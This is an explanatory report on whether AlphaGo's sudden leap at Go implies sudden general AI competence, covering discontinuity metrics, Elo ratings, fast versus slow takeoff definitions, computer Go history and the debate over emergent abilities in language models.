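# Do sudden gains on single tasks imply sudden general AI competence?

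## What counts as a sudden gain, and why takeoff speed depends on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved gradually over decades on some tasks and suddenly on a few. The best-known sudden gain came in the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo took computer play from the level of a strong amateur to better than the world champion in under two years. A year later, no AI system could yet run an office, which involves answering the post, keeping the accounts, noticing that a supplier has sent the wrong order and calming an angry client. Skill at one task had risen sharply without a visible rise in the broader ability that people usually mean by intelligence.

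The leap in Go matters beyond Go because it may tell us something about takeoff, researchers' term for a possible later transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that transforms the world or far exceeds people. If general ability could arrive as suddenly as strength at Go did, governments and companies might have very little warning, but if the leap was peculiar to Go, they could reasonably expect to live with weaker versions of powerful AI first. People disagree about which is right, partly because they use words like "sudden", "general" and "fast" to mean quite different things.

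### One task and many

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The frontier on a benchmark is the best performance any system has reached by a given date. Most graphs of AI progress plot a frontier, so a single exceptional system can move the line even if no other system has improved.

General competence means how well a system does across a wide range of tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) splits it into depth, meaning how well a system performs, and breadth, meaning across how many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system with plenty of both. The paper grades depth by the share of people a system outperforms. Two later works that apply this scheme to AlphaGo both treat it as narrow but grade its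 depth differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates it "Virtuoso", the level for the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it one level higher, at superhuman, and adds that it is not competent at anything except Go.

There are several ways to measure breadth, and the choice affects how much one leap can count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists ten components of human cognition and adds them into a total score, with each worth 10%. A system with a perfect mark in one component and nothing elsewhere gets 10%, and Go is much less than one component. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten headings, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, but they draw a profile across the ten and compare each with results from a sample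 of adults. They hypothesise that a significant weakness under even one heading will probably leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. In the office example, an assistant who reasons very well but forgets every conversation would be of little use at the front desk.

A high score can also mislead about the ability it is supposed to measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason. If Chollet is right, we should be cautious about treating even a broad set of good scores as evidence of general ability, and more cautious about a single spectacular score.

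### How to size a jump

From here on, this report uses a measure of suddenness from AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for abrupt progress. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines its size as the number of years the gain since the last record would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed.

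Suppose the best warehouse robot sorted 40 parcels a minute two years ago, and the record had been rising by 2 parcels a minute each year. A new robot sorts 70. The gain of 30 equals fifteen years of progress at the old rate, but only two years have passed, so this is a thirteen-year discontinuity. If the previous record had stood for fifteen years, the discontinuity would be zero, because 70 would be on the trend.

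AI Impacts classes a discontinuity of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. Whether a jump meets these thresholds depends on how researchers model the old trend. If the parcel record had been growing by 5% a year instead of by a fixed 2 parcels, going from 40 to 70 would represent about eleven and a half years of growth, the discontinuity would shrink to nine and a half years, and the new robot would no longer count as substantial. The group's researchers use their judgement to choose between straight lines and exponentials, and lean toward exponentials when the data are ambiguous.

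The choice of metric matters at least as much, because anyone can build a measure that jumps. One example AI Impacts gives of a metric not worth studying is the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to a staff member's street, around the time her household discovered the cheapest shop. A brand-new metric also jumps, since its first entry goes from zero to something, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases and considers measures that people were already trying to improve. A leap on an AI benchmark that was written last month, and that no developer had worked on, is therefore much weaker evidence than a leap on a problem with decades of effort behind it, such as Go.

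### Jumps, accelerations and surprises

A jump in level is easy to confuse with an acceleration, which is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In the parcel example, the record might jump to 70 and then go back to gaining 2 a year, or it might reach 44 on schedule and then gain 10 a year. The jump looks more dramatic at first, but ten years later the record would be 90 with the jump and 144 with the acceleration.

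In historical records, the rate of progress sometimes rises without a sudden jump and sometimes with one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds no jump in the land speed record of more than ten years' worth of earlier progress when it treats all vehicles as one series, yet the record's growth went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled car. Both changes occurred in superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. A compound discovered in 1987 raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year.

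When a jump first appears, nobody can tell whether it is a one-time gain or the start of a faster trend, because a single new point is compatible with both. As a working rule, AI Impacts researchers keep the old rate as their best guess for the future after one discontinuity, and start a new, faster trend only after two in a row. This is a convention, but it stops forecasters from projecting faster progress from a single result.

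Surprise differs from discontinuity because it depends on what people expected. If the engineers in the parcel business had all predicted a record of 41, a record of 44 would astonish them even though it is exactly on the trend. Conversely, many of the discontinuities that AI Impacts calculated were not very surprising, because the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that no particular next point should have shocked anyone. The group therefore reserves the label "robust" for jumps that a researcher judged to be a clear break from an established trend. Experts' failure to predict a jump is only weak evidence of a discontinuity, since experts can be bad at reading trends.

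### The Elo scale

For games like chess and Go, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts the share of points each will win. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With equal ratings, *d* is 0, the power of ten is 1, and each side can expect half the points. With a lead of 200, the exponent is −0.5 and ten to that power is about 0.316, so the stronger player should take 1/1.316, or about 76%, of the points. A lead of 400 gives about 91%, and 800 gives 99%.

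These percentages follow from the rule that every 400 Elo points of lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker's by ten, wherever the two players are on the scale. This makes Elo useful for comparing progress across decades. A player's percentage score against one fixed opponent is much less useful, because it levels off near 100% once the player is far stronger, and further improvement barely changes it.

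Ratings also let us apply the years-of-progress measure to games. Chess programs improved fairly steadily by this standard. AI Impacts points to a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, and its wider investigation found no jump worth more than ten years in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. A rating doesn't carry over to other activities. A program that gains a thousand points at Go has become far better at beating Go players, but we can't infer from its rating whether it could write a letter.

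### Fast and slow takeoff

Broadly, a fast takeoff leaves little time for the world to change beforehand, while a slow takeoff comes after years of large and visible change. Writers have tried to define the terms more exactly in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time between a system of roughly human level and one vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries).

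In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier period of slower, though still extraordinary, growth.

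Both stages would require growth far above ordinary rates. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% growth for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. The monthly tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of AI-driven explosive growth. It grades two as strong evidence, including the share of income that goes to capital rather than workers, but output growth remains around its historical average and the lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

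AI Impacts also checked whether the world economy had ever failed Christiano's test by doubling in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, although the records for that period are thin. The Industrial Revolution was not among these cases, so it counts as slow by this standard.

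The test relies on world output, an indirect measure, so AI systems could become very capable, or very dangerous, before the economic statistics moved much. Output might also never double within a single year, an outcome that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* treats separately as "no takeoff".

### Why "fast" and "discontinuous" are different claims

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose an economy takes eight years to double, then four, and each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before. Output never jumps, and the four-year doubling comes well before the one-year doubling, so this counts as slow under Christiano's test. Yet if the pattern could continue, infinitely many doublings would fit into sixteen years.

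*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such curves "continuous, but fast" and reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which could appear as a step in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. This usage is wider than AI Impacts' measure, which counts only jumps in level. AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by improving AI research, would not strictly be a discontinuity either, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that the difference might be hard to notice for people living through it.

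A discontinuity can also happen without a takeoff. The parcel robot would be a thirteen-year jump, but it would leave the world economy roughly unchanged.

The word "slow" is also misleading. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hear it as "a long time from now". Raemon would prefer to call slow takeoffs "smooth" and fast ones "sharp", but the original terms have stuck. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI would already be helping to build better AI in the early stages. In a sharp takeoff, developers would get little such help until near the end.

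What people should prepare for depends heavily on whether general ability arrives in a jump, which is why a leap in a board game came to matter in arguments about the future of the world economy. AI Impacts says that two much-discussed scenarios arguably require a large discontinuity: one in which a single party gains a decisive strategic advantage, and one in which the outcome depends on a single deployment. In a gradual takeoff, institutions have time to react, and developers can test systems that are each only somewhat stronger than the last.

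### The two inferences

The argument from Go to the world economy takes two inferences. The first is from a single task to general competence, that because one system improved suddenly at Go, a future system could improve suddenly at most of what people do. This inference depends on whether the cause of the improvement was specific to Go, such as its clear rules and the ease of generating practice games, or would also improve performance on many other tasks.

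The other goes from general competence to takeoff. It assumes that a broadly capable system has appeared suddenly and concludes that the world would change suddenly as a result. Whether it would depends on how quickly such a system could improve its successors, how quickly people would put it to work, and how much its weaker predecessors had already changed. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes the "sudden emergence" of AGI from its "explosive aftermath" in nearly the same way. Either could happen without the other. General competence might build up over many years and then, past some point, speed up research so much that the last stretch is very short. Or it might appear almost overnight, but the need for power stations, regulatory approval and customers might delay its wider effects by a decade.

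## How large the jump in computer Go was

AlphaGo's gain over earlier Go programs looks like anything from about one year of extra progress to more than ten, depending on which earlier period we use to set the trend. Part of the gain came from giving AlphaGo far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used.

### Amateur strength before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and each handicap stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank. Handicaps make it possible to compare early programs with professionals, who would otherwise have won nearly every game.

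Programs got much better after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by simulating many games that continue from it. Faster processors had done little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, but the new method could spread its simulations over as many processors as were available. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes this as the first time a Go program's strength scaled with hardware. On KGS, an internet server that ranks Go players, the program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). When programs reached 6 dan in March 2012, one player commented in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that many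 people had wrongly expected them to stall in the dan ranks.

That same month, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap. The match list at computer-go.info shows that Crazy Stone, a program by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, beat 9-dan professionals with four stones in 2013 and 2014. It lost to Chikun Cho with three stones in March 2015. In November 2015, the program DolBaram lost to the 7-dan professional Lian Xiao with four stones and again with five, and won only with six. For more than three years, the best publicly known programs had made no visible progress against professionals.

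### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, kept the tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains that the policy network predicts the next move. The developers trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then had it play thousands of games against versions of itself, adjusting it by trial and error towards moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

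A Go position typically offers a hundred or more legal moves. The policy network narrows the search tree by picking out the few worth considering, and the value network makes the tree shallower by evaluating positions without following every line to the end of the game. Before each turn, AlphaGo explores the tree many times, then plays the move that has done best in its simulations.

Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a loop that starts with a single network playing at random. The network combined with a search through possible moves chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the developers train the network to predict those moves and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the loop repeats.

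### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015, AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in private in London and won 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move, which suggests that this version was not yet far beyond him. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

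In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around New Year 2017. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, and after 40 days it beat Master in 89 of 100 games.

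The approximate Elo ratings below come from DeepMind's comparison of its programs. A GPU is a graphics chip that also works well for neural networks, and a TPU is a chip Google designed for neural networks.

| Program | Date | Main result | Elo | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | beat 9-dan professionals with four stones | 1,900 | no GPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,100 | 176 GPUs |
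| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,700 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,800 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | over 5,000 | 4 TPUs |

The 1,200-point rating gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan means that Crazy Stone would be expected to win about one game in a thousand. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* put Ke Jie at about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero at almost 5,200. If both ratings were right, Ke would win about one game in 5,600.

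The highest ratings are the least certain because they depend heavily on games between versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind attached a warning about this to its rating of AlphaGo Lee. A program could become very good at beating similar programs without improving as much against other opponents. AlphaGo had clearly passed the best human players by 2017, but estimates of how far it surpassed them depend on the exact ratings.

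### Adjusting for computers, data and people

The day before the Lee Sedol match began, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that people should at least slightly lower their estimate of how sudden the victory over Fan Hui was. His main reason was hardware. DeepMind's paper in the journal *Nature* in January 2016 included a test of the same program on different machines, with two seconds of thinking time per move. These are some of the results:

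| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

On the smallest machine, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. On the largest machine, it played like a professional. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 CPUs and no GPUs, so the largest AlphaGo had far more computing power. Brundage would rather track the best performance with little computing power separately from the best performance with a great deal.

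This is a fair objection to the headline comparison, but the same results suggest that AlphaGo didn't need a very large machine to be far ahead. Of the 987 rating points between the smallest and largest machines, 557 came from adding a second GPU. With only one GPU, forty parallel search processes had to share the chip, so they probably couldn't get network evaluations fast enough. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already about 800 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win about 99% of games. A research group could easily have afforded two GPUs in 2015.

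Facebook's program darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), combined tree search with a policy network that predicted human moves about as accurately as DeepMind's did. Running on 44 GPUs, it held a steady 5 dan on KGS, which Tian and Zhu considered on a par with Zen, DolBaram and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo, on a single machine, lost one of 500 games against a group of leading programs that included Zen and Crazy Stone. Unless darkforest was much stronger than its KGS rank suggests, AlphaGo had an advantage over it that extra GPUs did not make up for.

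Brundage's second adjustment is for data. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games on KGS, and he thought its strength might depend on them. He added that training it entirely through self-play would be more impressive, and that until DeepMind did this, nobody could say how much the human games had contributed. Nineteen months later, AlphaGo Zero showed that the human games weren't necessary. Other researchers also had access to human games in 2015, when Tian and Zhu trained on about 145,000 from a public KGS collection. Self-play instead needs computing power to generate millions of games.

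His third adjustment is for effort. Between 15 and 20 people, some with deep experience of computer Go, worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on darkforest. If a company puts a large expert team on a problem that small groups have been working on, we should expect faster progress even without a remarkable idea. I.B.M.'s chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a project of similar scale, but computer Go had never had one before AlphaGo.

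Other programs were also improving just before DeepMind's announcement. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. Darkforest had gained two or three ranks within months and came third in that month's KGS tournament, where a time-management bug made it lose a game to Zen from a winning position. Brundage concludes that this progress narrows AlphaGo's lead only slightly. Darkforest's climb probably deserves less weight than Zen19X's, because it brought Darkforest to a rank that Zen had already reached by 2012.

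The strongest evidence that the method mattered came later, when other teams copied it. Zen was 8 dan on KGS by July 2016, and its developers then added a value network, as *Zen19K 8d* (2016) reports. Later that year, Zen won one of three even games against Chikun Cho while running on four GPUs. Cho had beaten Crazy Stone in 2015 after giving it a three-stone handicap. By March 2017, both Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art could beat a 7-dan professional without a handicap. Programs were now playing at a professional level on far less hardware than AlphaGo Fan had used, though training them may have taken much more computing power than running them in matches.

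Hardware still affected the timing. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had tried the same algorithms 10 or 20 years later, better computers might have taken Go from amateur to superhuman level in one jump, while 10 or 20 years earlier the attempt would probably have failed. On this account, the size of a jump depends partly on how long a workable approach exists before someone puts serious resources into it.

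### What forecasters expected

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. According to Brundage, he was off by one year. Rémi Coulom told *Wired* that it would take about another decade. Silver and Hassabis wrote in their 2016 announcement that experts had expected to wait at least ten more years for a program that could beat an elite professional.

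Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the Fan Hui result as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go and took it as a warning about AI in general. He attributed the ten-year figure to DeepMind's researchers, but their announcement refers to what experts had predicted. A lead over predictions measures how much the result surprised experts, and it could differ greatly from the lead over any trend in the data.

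Experts were also more divided than the ten-year figure suggests. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question. In 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering of game AI experts around the same time, participants generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

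Yamashita's success doesn't prove that the trend was a reliable guide either, because a forecast can come close partly by luck when a slow period and a fast one cancel out. Progress on KGS slowed after he made his forecast, and Brundage thinks someone repeating the exercise in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date, though he doubts it would have been ten years away.

### The jump in years of progress

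We can roughly apply the AI Impacts measure of discontinuity by converting the match results into amateur ranks. The site computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, and a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½ ranks. By that conversion, Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya in March 2012 puts Zen at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan. The site rates HandTalk, the leading program at the end of 1997, at about 6 kyu, which is ten and a half ranks lower. Programs had therefore gained an average of about 0.74 ranks a year for just over fourteen years.

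At that rate, Go programs would have taken about 4.7 years from March 2012 to climb the 3.5 ranks to the level of a 9-dan professional, reaching it around the end of 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than a year ahead of this trend. DeepMind later judged AlphaGo Master to be three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. If so, programs gained 6.5 ranks between March 2012 and May 2017. That is nearly nine years of progress at the earlier rate in just over five years, a discontinuity of about three and a half years, which is well below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial one.

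Progress looks much slower if the trend starts in 2012. The best KGS rank went from 6 dan in March 2012 to a brief 7 dan in January 2016, or about one rank in four years. At that pace, closing the 3.5-rank gap between Zen and a 9-dan professional would have taken more than thirteen years. Someone who had watched only the most recent matches could reasonably have shared Coulom's pessimism.

The longer trend seems to me the better guide only in showing that a few flat years were nothing new, since it contains several slow and fast periods.

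The estimates of the programs' strength also have weaknesses. Early programs had fixed blind spots that a patient opponent could exploit. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, studied the commercial version of HandTalk until he could beat it while giving it 20 stones. If HandTalk was really weaker than 6 kyu, earlier progress was faster and AlphaGo's jump was smaller. The three-stone estimate for Master comes from games between DeepMind's own programs and may not hold against people.

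The apparent size of the jump also depends on whether it is measured in stones or Elo points. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Lee was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, or about 600 Elo points, while Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, or about 1,100 points. A jump near the top of the scale therefore looks larger in Elo than in stones.

After these adjustments, the method still produced a real gain, large enough to end a plateau of more than three years and take several programs past professional level within about eighteen months. The evidence for a jump equal to a full decade of progress is much weaker, because it depends on treating that plateau as the trend. Progress from 2015 to 2017 also looks more like a short acceleration than a single leap, with each new version of AlphaGo rated hundreds of points above the one before.

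### Chess and the climb from beginner to champion

Chess had no comparable jump, since none in the Swedish ratings amounted to ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out a jump in 2008 that amounted to four years. (The group's other discussion of chess dates a similar, slightly larger jump to 2007.) In 2008 a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the Swedish testers moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, so hardware probably explains part of the jump.

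The chess and Go records aren't fully comparable. The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its list doesn't show the effect of a company building an enormous machine for one match, as I.B.M. did with Deep Blue. The Go record includes that kind of effort. Chess programs had also used faster processors to search more deeply for decades, whereas Go programs gained little from them until 2006. As early as 1989, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later helped build Deep Blue, plotted the speed of chess computers against their strength to predict what it would take to beat the world champion.

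Over a longer period, progress in Go looks gradual as well. The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017, so they took more than thirty years to cross the human range. On the computer-go.info scale, that range covers about 38 ranks, from 30 kyu to 9-dan professional. Programs had climbed more than 34 of them before AlphaGo, whose jump covered roughly the last tenth of the range.

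People noticed those last ranks because they separate a strong club player from a world champion. These ranks may also have been unusually hard for the older methods, which had stopped making progress there.

### What carried over to other games

In December 2017, DeepMind showed that its approach to Go also worked for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned all three games through self-play, starting with only the rules. The three versions used the same algorithm and network design, and almost all the same settings. The main exception was the amount of randomness in the search, which the researchers scaled to the number of legal moves in each game.

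During training, AlphaZero passed the leading chess program Stockfish in four hours, the leading shogi program Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. These short times required 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games and another 64 to train the networks.

The size of AlphaZero's advance varied widely between games. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90, drew two and lost eight, for a lead of about 400. As *truth from zero* (2017) points out, some of the difference reflects chess itself, where strong programs draw so often that rating gaps shrink. Chess programmers had also spent decades refining their methods, so a new approach had less room to surpass them. The same algorithm can produce a large jump on one task and a modest improvement on another, depending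 on how good the existing programs are.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that an approach could be both general and strong. The generality was in the training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random play, so nothing learned in Go carried over to chess. Each network takes in a board position and produces move probabilities and an expected result, so it cannot take text as input.

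Brundage wrote in 2016 that AI progress had largely been towards "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would need, among other things, to transfer what it learned on one task to another, and he thought that kind of AI had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

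## Why the score on one task can jump while ability rises steadily

Ranks and Elo ratings are useful for measuring the jump in Go because both keep rising as long as players get stronger. Most AI benchmarks instead report the percentage of tasks a system gets right, which can rise suddenly even when systems improve at a constant rate. This explains at least part of some of the best-known leaps in AI, but others remain after researchers change the scoring.

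### The S-shaped curve of a single task

Suppose a weightlifter's best lift rises by a kilogram a month and varies by a few kilograms from day to day. She almost always fails to lift 110 kilograms while her average is below 100, succeeds about half the time when her average reaches 110, and almost always succeeds once it passes 120. A coach who writes down only whether she made the lift will record a long run of failures, some months of mixed results, and then a long run of successes.

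*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a model's performance as a continuous hidden score, which many AI benchmarks turn into a pass or a fail at some threshold. The pass rate can therefore change sharply while the hidden score rises smoothly.

A common equation for the pass rate is the logistic curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(a-t)}}$$

Here *a* is the system's ability, *t* is the task threshold (the ability at which a system succeeds about half the time), and *s* sets how steep the curve is. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent. If ability rises by one unit a year and *s* is 2, the success rate changes like this:

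| Years from reaching the threshold | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the success rate rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first year of the table and by 38 in the third.

A careless analyst could mistake this for a discontinuity. A straight line through the results from three years and one year before the threshold rises by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the 76 points gained over the next two years would have taken thirteen years, eleven more than they did, which would count as a substantial discontinuity. An exponential curve through the same two results would show no jump.

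How steeply a score rises as ability improves depends on the task. If a benchmark consists of very similar questions, a system that can answer one can usually answer the rest, so the score rises quickly. The score rises more gradually when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

### Twenty steps in a row

Scores on long tasks often rise steeply as ability improves because a single mistake can ruin the whole task. Suppose an AI assistant pays a supplier's invoice in 20 steps, and a mistake at any step sends the wrong payment. If the assistant gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>.

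| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy per step rises 4 points and the completion rate rises 46. The 4-point gain understates the improvement, since the assistant now makes a fifth as many mistakes, but nothing in the right-hand column looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

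This happens later for longer tasks. An assistant needs about 87% accuracy per step to complete a 5-step task half the time. It needs about 97% for a 20-step task and about 99.3% for a 100-step task.

Progress before the steep part is also hard to see. If the assistant's success rate per step rose from 60% to 70%, it would go from completing about one 20-step task in 27,000 to about one in 1,250. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, it would very likely score zero both times.

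Real mistakes aren't independent. An assistant that misreads the order will probably get several later steps wrong too, so its mistakes fall in fewer tasks and it completes more of them than *p*<sup>20</sup> predicts. It may also catch its own mistakes. If an assistant with 90% accuracy learned to fix half its mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 95% and its completion rate would roughly triple.

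### The claim that abilities emerge

The argument over scoring became serious with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Scores on some individual tasks didn't follow this pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it.

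OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

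Another test, Word in Context, shows how badly extrapolation could fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a benchmark demands an exactly correct final answer, many small improvements can leave the score unchanged until they add up to a correct answer. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near random. But some jumps were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, so they considered this explanation incomplete.

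### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the case that scoring was the main cause. Suppose a model with *N* parameters has a loss of ℓ(*N*) per token, which falls smoothly as *N* grows. The model picks the right token with probability *e*<sup>−ℓ(*N*)</sup>, so if an answer must have *k* correct tokens,

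$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-k\,\ell(N)}$$

This works like the invoice example, with *k* tokens in place of 20 steps. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives about *k*(1 − *e*<sup>−ℓ(*N*)</sup>), which changes much more evenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes a test in which four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With exact-match scoring, performance on the longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Adding more test problems showed that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, at a rate above chance.

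Many of the claimed cases of emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match. The other gave a multiple-choice answer full marks if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. Under the second rule, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 40% to 49% on a two-option question still scores zero, but at 51% it gets full marks.

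The 92% would be less striking if BIG-Bench scored most of its tasks by those two rules anyway. Another test avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

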